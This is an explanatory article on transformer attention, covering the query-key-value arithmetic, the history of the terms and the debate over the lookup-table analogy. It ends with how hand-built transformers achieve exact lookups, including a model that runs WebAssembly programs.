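# Is transformer attention a lookup table? What the analogy explains, where it fails, and what researchers use instead

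## What an attention layer computes

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, most often text, and is the standard design for large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Attention is the operation that moves information from one position in a text to another. Explanations often describe it as a table lookup, in which the system compares a query with a set of keys and returns the value belonging to the matching key. How far this analogy holds depends on the arithmetic of attention.

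GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral are all decoders (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, draft of *Speech and Language Processing*). A decoder takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. To write, it picks a word from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Everything below is about decoders unless stated otherwise.

### Tokens, vectors and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) give "hat" and "learn" as single tokens, while the misspelling "laern" breaks into "la" and "ern". The model has a learned vector, a list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. Its first step, before attention, is to fetch the vector for each token in the text. This step is a literal table lookup, with one row per token and an exact match every time. The vectors had 512 numbers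 each in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models.

The fetched vector is the starting value of a running vector at that position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds the result of its computation back in. Because layers only add, what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them writes its negative. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities for the next token.

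A transformer is a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, which applies the same small network to every position separately. In the original model, this network expanded each position's 512 numbers to 2,048, replaced the negative ones with zero and compressed the result back to 512. Feed-forward layers typically hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026), but only attention layers mix information across positions. The course notes *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) therefore describe attention as communication between the residual streams of different tokens.

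Without attention, a transformer can use only the present token to predict the next one. Elhage and colleagues consider such a model, a transformer with no layers. At best it can reproduce the statistics of word pairs, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Those statistics are not enough to continue Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The sentence could go on "was too tired", where "it" is the chicken, or "was too wide", where "it" is the road. To continue sensibly, the model needs information from both nouns in the vector at "it", because the text so far does not settle which one is meant.

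### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. We will describe how one head computes its output for position $i$ in the text. We write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at that position, which has $d$ numbers.

The head begins by multiplying residual-stream vectors by three learned matrices:

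$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

These are the query at position $i$ and the key and value at each position $j$, named after the parts of a lookup. Every position has all three. The positions that attend to a token use its key and value, while its query is used to update the token itself. The query and key have $d_k$ numbers each, and the value has $d_v$. In the original model, $d$ was 512 and $d_k$ and $d_v$ were both 64, so each projection produces a vector with an eighth as many numbers, and a head can use only a small part of what the residual stream contains.

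Next comes the comparison. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, meaning that it multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the products, and divides by the square root of $d_k$. The result is the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues included the division because dot products grow with the number of components in the vectors, $d_k$. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 64 components its typical size is around 8. They suspected that scores this large would push the next step, the softmax, into a region where the gradients needed for training almost vanish.

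A decoder must also keep later tokens out of the calculation, or it could read the answer it is supposed to predict. The causal mask takes care of this by setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity whenever $j$ comes after $i$. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}$$

Here $l$ runs over all positions up to and including $i$. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, which is why masked positions drop out. All the other weights are positive, and together they sum to 1. (Terminology varies in the literature. Tarasov and colleagues call these weights "attention scores", whereas Jurafsky and Martin keep "score" for the number before the softmax, which avoids a good deal of confusion.)

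Finally the head averages the values using those weights, and multiplies the average by a fourth learned matrix, $W_O$, which brings it back from $d_v$ numbers to $d$:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The layer adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$, along with the outputs of the other heads. Vaswani and colleagues describe this step as joining the averages from all heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent, because the large matrix splits into one block per head. Their version makes it clear that the heads in a layer act independently and that their contributions add up.

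Most readers will first meet all this in the compact form of the 2017 paper,

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of every position, the symbol $\top$ marks a transposed matrix, and the softmax acts on each row separately. This form leaves out the causal mask and $W_O$. It is also more general than the case above, because the queries need not come from the same text as the keys and values. In the original translation model, some layers took their queries from the translation in progress and their keys and values from the sentence to be translated.

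A single head can look at every position, but it has to average what it finds. Vaswani and colleagues use several heads because this averaging blurs together information that may need to stay separate. Eight heads can weight the same text in eight ways. Each works with vectors an eighth of the full size, so together they take about as much computation as one full-sized head.

### A worked example with three positions

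Suppose the head is computing its output for the third position of a text, and its scores for positions 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 0. For simplicity, let the values at those positions be the single numbers 10, 20 and 60.

| Position | Score | Exponential of score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 10 | 6.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 20 | 4.89 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 60 | 5.40 |
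| Total | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | 16.95 |

The output is about 16.95, which is not the value at any position. Position 1 matches the query best and has the value 10, but the other two positions pull the average upward. Position 3 is the worst match, with 9% of the weight, but it supplies nearly a third of the output because its value is large. The size of each position's contribution therefore depends on both its weight and its value.

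If the residual stream at position 3 is also a single number, 4, and $W_O$ multiplies by 0.5, the head adds about 8.47 to the stream, which becomes 12.47.

The example also shows what the scaling does. With 64-component vectors, scores of 2, 1 and 0 correspond to raw dot products of 16, 8 and 0. Feeding the raw numbers into the softmax would put 99.97% of the weight on position 1 and give an output of about 10.003, which is position 1's value for most purposes. Scaling keeps the ranking of the positions but shrinks the gaps between their scores. The softmax depends only on these gaps, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would produce exactly the same weights as 2, 1 and 0.

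### How position enters

The dot product does not itself depend on a token's position. If two positions have the same residual-stream vector, they get the same key, and a query scores them equally however far away each one is. The model therefore needs some encoding of position. Vaswani and colleagues added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector before the first layer, with wavelengths ranging from about 6 positions to about 63,000. They got nearly identical results with learned position vectors.

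*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed rotary encoding, which *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes as a core component of modern transformers. The method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rotations affect the dot product only through the difference between them, so the score depends on the contents of the two vectors and the distance between their tokens. A given query and key therefore score the same at positions 5 and 8 as at 105 and 108.

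The older method adds position to the residual stream, so it can end up in the values as well as the keys. Rotary encoding acts only on the scores. With either method, where a head attends can depend on both content and position, and some heads depend almost entirely on position, for instance by always attending to the previous token.

### What training fixes and what each text changes

Training sets the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. For one head of the original size, they contain 64 × 512 numbers each, 131,072 in total. These numbers are the same for every text and at every position, while the model computes the queries, keys, values, scores and attention weights anew for each text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that giving a model a prompt does not update its learned parameters. It changes only the context and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes along the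 way.

So if attention has a table at all, the model computes its entries from the text using learned weights. In the first layer, the key for "bank" is the same in every sentence, apart from any effect of position. In later layers, its key and value also depend on context, because earlier heads have added information from words like "river" or "loan" to the residual stream at "bank".

The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions, so the keys and values at those positions never change once the model has computed them. During text generation, implementations save them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. At each step, the model computes a query, key and value for the newest token only. It adds the key and value to the cache, compares the query with all the cached keys and averages the cached values. The cache does not store old queries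 because later steps don't use them.

The cache takes up a lot of memory. Tarasov and colleagues give its size by multiplying the number of layers, the number of texts in progress, the length of each text, the number of key-value heads, the size of each head and the bytes per number, then doubling the result because the cache holds both keys and values. A model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and two bytes per number would need about 131 kilobytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for one text of 100,000 tokens. To save memory, many designs let several query heads share one set of keys and values. Another design stores a single compressed vector per token and reconstructs each head's keys and values from it.

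The cache doesn't change the attention calculation, even though it looks like a database. An indexed table can go straight to the right entry, but standard attention has to read the whole cache for every token the model generates, because every saved position gets some weight.

### Why interpretability research needs a good description

The formula specifies exactly what a head computes but reveals very little about what a particular head in a trained model is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that out by reverse-engineering the computations inside trained networks. Elhage and colleagues compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hope it will help explain safety problems in current models and perhaps anticipate those in future ones. Their paper was a modest start, mostly limited to models with at most two layers and no feed-forward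 layers.

Elhage and colleagues made much of their progress by rewriting the formula in equivalent forms. They argue that the form that runs fastest on a computer is probably not the easiest for people to understand. Splitting the calculation into queries, keys and values is efficient, but the individual numbers in a key need not mean anything, because rotating all of a head's queries and keys together leaves every score unchanged. The researchers therefore often skip the three vectors and work with two products of the learned matrices. One determines where a head attends, and the other determines what it moves.

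How researchers describe attention affects what they conclude from the same measurements. In the example above, a researcher who thinks of attention as fetching the best match will see the weight of 0.665 on position 1 and expect the head to pass on a 10. It actually passes on 16.95, so any explanation of the later layers that assumes 10 will be using the wrong input.

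## What the lookup picture claims, where it came from and who disputes it

A lookup table is a store of key-value pairs. Given a query, it returns the value whose key equals the query, and if there is no such key it reports a miss. Python's dictionary is a familiar example, and the blog post *"Soft" Dictionary Keys* uses one to introduce attention:

```python
m = {"dog": 10, "cat": 2, "tiger": 5, 8: 12}
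m["dog"]     # returns 10
m["lion"]    # KeyError: 'lion'
```

The query "lion" fails even though the table contains another big cat, because a dictionary only tests whether two keys are equal. Python converts each key to an integer, called a hash, and uses that to find the entry. The hash doesn't reflect the word's meaning, so Python can't use it to find the most similar animal.

### A dictionary and a soft lookup side by side

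A soft lookup averages all the stored values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. For the same data, each key can have its own place in a list of four numbers, so that "dog" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "cat" is (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The dot products of the query "dog" with the four keys are then 1, 0, 0 and 0. If these numbers serve directly as weights, the answer is still 10, and the arithmetic is equivalent to the dictionary lookup.

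The softmax changes the result by turning those scores into a weight of 0.475 for "dog" and 0.175 for each of the other keys, which gives a weighted average of 8.08. Suppose "lion" is a list of four zeros, which matches nothing. All four scores are then 0, all four weights are 0.25, and the soft lookup returns 7.25, the plain average of all the values in the table.

| Query | Dictionary | Soft lookup | Soft lookup, scores multiplied by 10 |
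|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 10 | 8.08 | 10.00 |
| "lion" | KeyError | 7.25 | 7.25 |

Multiplying the scores by 10 puts 99.99% of the weight on "dog" and brings the answer to within a thousandth of the dictionary's. It doesn't change the result for "lion", because ten times zero is zero. Larger scores can make a soft lookup behave almost exactly like a dictionary when there is a match, but they don't give it a way to indicate that there is no match.

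A soft lookup can answer a query that matches no key. "Animal" is not a key in the table, and a programmer who wanted an entry for it would have to add one by hand. *"Soft" Dictionary Keys* gives a hypothetical example of a model that has learned to spread the query over "dog", "cat" and "tiger" with weights of 0.33, 0.36 and 0.31. It would return 5.57, a weighted average of their values. Softness also makes training by gradient descent possible, because a small change in the query changes the answer slightly, whereas a dictionary's answer either stays the same or jumps.

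### How attention acquired keys and values

Attention was introduced before the terms "key" and "value" were used to describe it. In 2014, neural translation systems typically used one network to compress the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector and a second network to write the translation from that vector. Quality dropped sharply on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept one vector, called an annotation, for every source word. Before writing each word, their system scored every annotation against the current state of the translating network, used a softmax to turn the scores into weights, and took the weighted average of the annotations. In models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

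This was already a soft lookup, but each entry had only one vector, the annotation, which both determined the score and supplied the content. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote about alignment between words and a "soft" search through the sentence. They used the word "attention" in only one passage, as an intuition, which Arora notes with surprise in *Some intuitions about transformers*.

They also wanted an average because the right translation of a word can depend on the words around it. For example, their system translated "the man" as "l'homme". French has four words for "the", and the right one depends on the noun, so a system that used only "the" would lack the information to choose. Soft alignment let the model use "the" and "man" together.

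Later that year Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, came closer to the vocabulary of computing. They attached a memory to a neural network, in the form of a matrix in which each row is one location. An ordinary computer reads one location at a time. Graves and colleagues made reading "blurry", so that every read returns a weighted average of all the rows, because they wanted to train the whole system by gradient descent. In what they called content-based addressing, the network emits a vector $k$, and the weight on row $i$ of the memory $M$ is

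$$w(i) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \, \text{sim}(k, M_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\beta \, \text{sim}(k, M_j)\right)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sharpens the weights, much as multiplying by 10 did above. The formula is very close to the one in transformers, but the vector $k$, which Graves and colleagues called the key, does the job of a transformer's query. The rows had no separate keys and values, so the network searched the same rows that it read from. It only had to produce an approximation of part of a stored item to recover the whole item.

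Graves and colleagues found that searching by content was not enough. A program that multiplies $x$ by $y$ has to find $x$ whatever number it currently holds, so $x$ needs an address that doesn't depend on its content. They added a second mechanism that could shift the weights from one location to the next, and found it essential for some kinds of generalisation.

Separate keys and values are useful because the words that help a system find an answer are often different from the answer. Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, built a system to answer questions about films. They stored the fact that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner* as an entry whose key was the film and the relation "directed by", and whose value was "Ridley Scott". A second entry, with Scott in the key and the film as the value, was for questions about which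 films he directed. When the source was ordinary text, the key could be a window of several words and the value just the name at its centre.

The system built by Miller and colleagues looks the most like a database of all the systems in this history. It first used an index to discard every entry whose key shared no words with the question, ignoring very common words. In the next stage, which they called lookup or addressing, a softmax over the remaining keys produced the weights. A reading stage then used those weights to average the values. The system added the result to the question and could repeat the process. With a hand-built database of film facts, it answered 93.9% of test questions correctly, compared with 78.5% for a similar network that did not separate keys from values. With Wikipedia articles, the figures were 76.2% and 69.9%.

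Other groups made the same split around this time. In *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016), Gulcehre and colleagues divided each memory cell into an address learned during training and a content part that started empty for each new task.

In *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling*, Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to next-word prediction. They noticed that earlier language models with attention used one output vector for three purposes: predicting the next word, serving as a key, and carrying content for later predictions. They suspected this made training harder, so they split the vector into three equal parts, one for each purpose. The model compared the key at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, so it still had no separate query.

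Giving each job its own numbers helped. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity (roughly, how many words the model is choosing between, so lower is better) fell from 82.0 with ordinary attention to 78.2 with separate keys and values, and to 75.8 with the three-way split. All three models had the same number of parameters. But they mostly attended to the last five positions, so Daniluk and colleagues also tried a model with no attention, which joined together pieces of its last few outputs. Its perplexity was 75.9, so on this data there was little sign that searching the memory was necessary.

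The transformer followed a few months later. Vaswani and colleagues defined attention as a function that maps a query and a set of key-value pairs, all vectors, to an output vector that is a weighted sum of the values. The query now had its own learned matrix, like the key and the value.

| Work | What the system searches with | What it compares that with | What it averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahdanau and colleagues | State of the translating network | Annotations | The same annotations |
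| Graves and colleagues | "Key" | Memory rows | The same rows |
| Miller and colleagues | Question, or query | Keys | Values |
| Daniluk and colleagues | Current key | Earlier keys | Values |
| Vaswani and colleagues | Query | Keys | Values |

It is unclear exactly how these words reached the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues cite Bahdanau and colleagues and the memory network that Miller and colleagues had extended, but not *Neural Turing Machines*, Miller and colleagues or Daniluk and colleagues. They never call attention a lookup or compare it to a dictionary, but they evidently had some kind of memory in mind, because they mention "memory keys and values" when explaining how the half of their model that produces the translation reads the source sentence. Other people have interpreted their definition of attention as a lookup table, but it specifies only a weighted sum.

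### Five claims to test

Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, an introduction for applied mathematicians, gives a typical version of the analogy. Serret begins with a database that returns the value whose key equals the query, and then describes attention as an analogous operation that returns a weighted combination of values. Someone who took the first half literally would be making five claims about an attention head:

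1. The head selects one entry.
2. A query without a match returns nothing.
3. The value comes back unchanged.
4. A match means that the query and the key are alike.
5. The query, the key and the value are each meaningful objects, in the way that "dog" and 10 are.

All five hold for the Python dictionary, at least if its programmer chose sensible keys, but the first three already fail for a soft lookup.

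Softmax attention gives every visible position some weight, so the first claim is never exactly true. People who use the analogy often reply that it is nearly true. *Noise-Robust Quantum State Characterization for Remote State Preparation with Deep Learning*, a 2026 physics paper, explains attention as a search for a library book, in which irrelevant books receive negligible weight. But many small weights can add up to a large share of the total. Suppose one book is relevant, 1,000 are not, and each irrelevant book's attention score is 5 points lower. Each irrelevant book then gets less than a hundredth of the relevant book's weight, but together they get 87% of the total. Whether a head comes close to selecting one entry depends on the gaps between the scores and on the length of the text.

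The second claim fails because the weights have to sum to 1. Even if every score in a text is very low, the softmax still distributes the full weight among the positions, as it did for "lion". A model can only imitate a miss, for example by putting the weight on a position whose value is close to zero.

The third claim fails because an average of several values is generally not equal to any of them. Even a head that put all its weight on one position would add $W_O v_j$ to the residual stream, not $v_j$.

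The last two claims also apply to a soft lookup, though the fourth becomes a matter of degree. The more a key resembles the query, the more weight it gets. Graves and colleagues built this in by measuring cosine similarity directly between the emitted vector and the stored rows. In a transformer, queries and keys come from different learned matrices, so two positions with identical residual-stream vectors need not match each other. Vaswani and colleagues called the relation between query and key "compatibility", a more careful word than similarity. They found that shrinking the queries and keys from 64 numbers to 16 lowered their BLEU score from 25.8 to 25.1, which suggested to them that compatibility is not easy to determine and that something more sophisticated than a dot product might do better.

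The fifth claim was true by construction for Miller and colleagues, because people chose what went into each key and value. In a transformer, training sets the contents of the query, key and value vectors, which don't have to make sense to a person. This is one reason Elhage and colleagues often work without the three vectors. A soft lookup can work whether or not a person can make sense of them, so the softmax formula alone doesn't settle the fifth claim.

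### The dispute

In March 2026 a commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, wrote that "serious people don't talk about self-attention as lookup tables anymore" and that the analogy had never been a good one. (In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence.) The commenter was responding to an article about a transformer with a small computer built into its weights, and thought the article was vague and short of equations. In later replies, the commenter said the analogy yields almost no useful insight and recommended thinking about kernel smoothing or multiplicative interactions between features.

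Another user replied that the picture is popular with computational complexity theorists, who study which problems a given kind of machine can solve and what resources it needs. To prove that transformers can carry out some computation, they often construct one that does it, choosing the weights by hand, and this is easier if they treat attention as a lookup. The original commenter accepted this as an important but niche qualification and acknowledged that some people find the analogy useful.

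In a separate discussion on the forum, readers differed in how useful they found the analogy. One had never understood the database explanation and instead thought of attention as a series of linear transformations that relate every token to every other. Another understood queries and keys better after reading a critic of the terminology. A third wondered whether the value in "The cat eats his soup" was the number, perhaps 0.99, that measures how relevant "cat" is to "his". That number is the attention weight. The mistake is understandable, because a dictionary has nothing that corresponds to a weight.

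An engineer who compresses models professionally defended the three roles in the same discussion. In the engineer's account, the query controls which features a token is sensitive to, the key controls which of its features are visible to other tokens, and the value controls what goes into the weighted sum. The engineer had also tried removing each of the three projections from a GPT-2-style model and training it from scratch, and quality fell every time. This is some evidence that all three matrices are useful, but weaker evidence that their names fit, since a model could make good use of a matrix that does something other than what its name suggests. An opponent replied that words such as "sensitivity" have no clear mathematical meaning.

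These are the opinions of a few people who felt strongly enough to post, so we can't infer from them what most researchers think. People have also written longer criticisms, and their objections differ.

In the notes *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023, last updated April 2026), the statistician Shalizi complains mostly about the names. Shalizi calls them "wishful mnemonics", a phrase the AI researcher Drew McDermott coined for naming parts of a program after what the programmer hopes they do. The main target is "attention", because human attention is selective, while the mechanism gives some weight to every available vector. Shalizi had read the transformer paper several times and could follow the mathematics, but couldn't see what attention was supposed to be doing until realizing it was a form of kernel smoothing, a statistical method from the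 1960s that estimates an unknown value by averaging known ones.

On queries, keys and values Shalizi is milder. The notes guess that the terms come from imagining a continuous version of an associative array, which is the general name for structures like Python's dictionary, and grant that one could think of it that way. They also concede that many people may get more from the array than from kernel smoothing. (Another guess in the notes is that "head" is a relic of the read/write head of a Turing machine. Graves and colleagues did use the word in that sense, although this doesn't prove that the transformer got it from them.)

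Some critics think the lookup picture focuses on the wrong part of the process. Arora prefers to think of attention as information flow, because one head often moves information to a position where a head in a later layer can find it, and a description of a single lookup leaves out that cooperation. Gwern (2025), in *You Could've Invented Transformers*, dismisses the standard account as "QKV mumbo-jumbo" and describes attention as a way of spreading multiplicative interactions across a long sequence. But Gwern's own tutorial outline suggests that it may help to begin with hard attention on a few tokens, which is much closer to a lookup table, and then soften it by asking why the other tokens shouldn't contribute.

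Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, argues that the picture of attention as a content-addressable lookup is incomplete because it explains little about how a model represents structure, such as who did what to whom. In "Mary spoke to John", the model has to connect "Mary" with the role of speaker and "John" with the role of listener. Dhayalkar proposes that keys encode roles and values encode whatever fills them, so a query for the speaker retrieves "Mary". Attention still retrieves values by keys in this account, which is more specific about what the keys and values contain. Dhayalkar offers it as a conceptual framework and admits that real heads often mix several functions and blur the roles together.

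Part of the argument is about words. Anyone who calls attention a lookup and then explains that it averages all the values has abandoned the first three claims, and is using the same formula as someone who calls it kernel smoothing. The two sides do disagree about whether the terms "match", "key" and "value" help people predict what a trained head will do.

### Where researchers still use the picture

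Researchers still use the language of lookup in recent papers, though a handful of examples can't show how common it is. Most of these papers use it to mean soft lookup. The physics paper with the library analogy describes attention as soft retrieval rather than the selection of a single item. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) relates attention to a classic model of associative memory and uses the phrase "softmax memory lookup" for the general case in which values differ from keys.

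Researchers who build transformers by hand use "lookup" in a stricter sense. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) includes a recipe called "index lookup", in which each position specifies the index of another position and retrieves the value stored there. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, compiles descriptions of Turing machines into transformer weights and uses attention to read symbols from the machine's tape. Bates had to add an extra key-value pair to supply a default answer when nothing matches, because softmax attention has no built-in way to handle a failed lookup.

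In these constructions, the designer makes attention work as a lookup. Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, use the lookup picture as a hypothesis about models that others have trained. They propose that queries act as retrieval cues, keys as an index and values as the stored content, by analogy with theories of human memory. To test this in several open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, they took pairs of prompts with similar structure and the same number of tokens but different correct answers. While a model processed the first prompt, they replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the second, then restored the originals after the model produced its first new token.

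With the values replaced, the models gave the second prompt's answer in 50% (Olmo 2) to 90% (Qwen 2.5) of cases. With both keys and values replaced, they gave it every time. With only the keys replaced, they rarely gave it, but they gave the first prompt's correct answer only 30% to 40% of the time. Dinh and colleagues compare this last result to forgetting, where the content is still in memory but the person can't reach it.

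The experiment supports the view that keys help determine where information comes from and values determine what arrives, though the formula for attention almost guarantees that much. A head can carry content from one position to another only through values, so replacing them all should bring in content from the other prompt under any description of attention, including kernel smoothing. The results don't show whether the heads selected single entries, or whether the matching keys resembled their queries.

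Engineers have a more practical use for the analogy, because decades of work on databases have produced fast and compact search methods. *LOOKAT* (2026) borrows one of these methods to shrink the key-value cache. It replaces a key of 64 numbers with four small integers, each pointing to one of 256 patterns in its own learned codebook. If each number in the original key takes two bytes, the key shrinks from 128 bytes to 4. For each new query, the method computes dot products with all 1,024 patterns once and keeps the results in a table. It can then estimate the score of any stored key by looking up the four relevant results and adding them.

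But the justification in *LOOKAT* takes the analogy too far. It compares attention to a vector database, which ranks stored vectors by their dot product with a query and returns the best ones, and argues that attention needs only the correct ranking, not the exact scores. The ranking is enough for a database that returns its top ten results, but an attention head's output also depends on the gaps between scores. That is why scaling changed the output of the earlier three-position example without changing the ranking. Compressed keys can still work well if the estimated scores stay close to the true ones, which is a stricter requirement than keeping them in order.

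## When attention performs an exact lookup

A soft lookup gives almost the same answer as a dictionary when the best score is far enough above the rest. The gap needed depends on the number of positions.

### How large the gap must be

Suppose a head compares a query with $n$ positions, and the best score beats each of the others by at least $g$. Dividing every exponential in the softmax by the largest one leaves a 1 for the best position and at most $e^{-g}$ for each of the other $n-1$. The weight on the best position is therefore at least

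$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-g}}$$

To guarantee a weight of $w$, the gap has to be $\ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$.

| Positions | Gap for a weight of 2/3 | Gap for 0.99 | Gap for 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 18.4 | 23.0 |

Going from a thousand positions to a million adds 6.9 to the required gap, whatever the target weight. The formula covers the worst case, in which all the other scores are exactly $g$ below the best one. A smaller gap is enough if most of the other scores are much lower.

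Attention can support an exact lookup when the target position has more than 2/3 of the weight, if a later layer cleans up the result. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) proves this for stored vectors that contain only −1, 0 and 1. The other positions together contribute less than 1/3 in either direction to each entry of the average. A stored 1 therefore produces an average above 1/3, a stored −1 produces an average below −1/3, and a stored 0 produces an average between those thresholds. The next feed-forward layer can use the thresholds to recover the original vector exactly.

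In exact arithmetic, no finite score gap gives one position all the weight. But computers round, and *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that a gap of 256 is enough in 32-bit arithmetic. The softmax program in that proof subtracts the best score from all the others, so the losing positions have exponentials of at most $e^{-256}$, or about $10^{-111}$. The smallest positive 32-bit number is around $10^{-45}$, so the losing weights all round to zero and the winner gets exactly 1, regardless of the number of positions. *The Transformer Cookbook* recommends the same trick for hand-built models, multiplying the queries by a number large enough to make the losing exponentials round to zero.

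### Addresses on a parabola

Someone who builds a transformer by hand can choose keys that guarantee a gap. Suppose a memory has slots with whole-number addresses. Give slot $i$ the key $(2i, -i^2)$, and use the query $(j, 1)$ to ask for slot $j$. Their dot product is

$$2ij - i^2 = j^2 - (i-j)^2$$

The term $j^2$ is the same for every key, so the score depends only on the distance between the two addresses, and it is highest when they are equal. For $j = 3$ and five slots, the scores are as follows. (The usual division by $\sqrt{2}$ is left out, because a multiplier can make up for it.)

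| Address | Key | Score | Weight | Weight with scores × 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 5 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| 2 | (4, −4) | 8 | 0.208 | 0.005 |
| 3 | (6, −9) | 9 | 0.564 | 0.990 |
| 4 | (8, −16) | 8 | 0.208 | 0.005 |
| 5 | (10, −25) | 5 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

The raw scores leave 44% of the weight on the wrong slots. Multiplying the scores by about 5.3 reduces this to 1%, nearly all of it on the correct slot's two neighbours. Adding more slots makes almost no difference, because a slot's score falls with the square of its distance from the correct one. The same multiplier works for a million slots, although the worst-case formula would require a gap of 18.4 between the correct slot's score and the others.

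Even 1% can be too much for exact computation. If the slots hold bytes, which range from 0 to 255, the neighbours could shift the answer by more than 2. A multiplier of about 7 keeps the error below one half, so rounding to the nearest whole number gives the right byte.

The drawback of this code is that the numbers get large. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number only up to about 16.8 million (4,096 squared), so beyond address 4,096 the scores of neighbouring slots can round to the same number.

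Addresses can also be written in binary, with −1 in place of 0, as Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) did in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*. A matching address then scores at least 2 more than any other, and the numbers stay small, but the key needs one component for every bit. Addresses can instead be spaced evenly around a circle. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), one hand-written head uses steps of 30° to find the previous position and multiplies its query by 200. The score gap is $200 \times (1 - \cos 30°)$, or about 27, so each wrong position gets at most a few trillionths of the weight. With more addresses, the points on the circle are closer together, so the multiplier has to be larger.

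| Code, with 1,024 addresses | Numbers per key | Smallest gap before scaling | Multiplier for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 2 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Binary | 10 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.00002 | about 281,000 |

### A computer built from lookups

In March 2026, the applied-AI company Percepta announced a transformer that runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. The announcement, on its blog *Field Notes*, prompted the Hacker News dispute about lookup tables. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) explains that the model contains an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that C compiles to.

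A decoder can only append tokens, so it can't overwrite a memory slot as an ordinary computer does. Percepta's model instead writes a log of everything the program does. To add 3 and 5, it writes an entry that puts 3 on a stack, another that puts 5 there, and a third that replaces both with 8. When the program reads from a memory address, a head uses the parabolic code to find the value most recently logged for that address. The model in Tzamos's example code has seven layers and a residual stream of 36 numbers, divided among 18 heads with two numbers each.

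If the program has stored two values at address 3, the code as described gives both entries the same key and therefore the same score. Tzamos's heads average tied values, so the lookup returns the average of the two instead of the newer one. A builder could fix this by adding a term to the key that grows slowly with time, which gives the newer entry a slightly higher score.

Even in this model, some attention is not lookup. If all keys are equal, a head averages every value so far, and multiplying by the number of positions gives their sum. The model uses such sums to track quantities like stack depth. For example, two additions to the stack and one removal have the values +1, +1 and −1. Their average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct depth of 1.

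Two-number keys also make the search fast. The dot product measures how far a key lies in the direction of the query, so the highest-scoring key is always on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form if stretched around all the keys. Along the hull, the scores rise to a single peak and then fall, so the search can discard half of the remaining keys at each step and needs about 20 steps for a million keys. All the keys of the parabolic code lie on the hull, so searching only the hull excludes none of them, and the time saved comes from having them in order.

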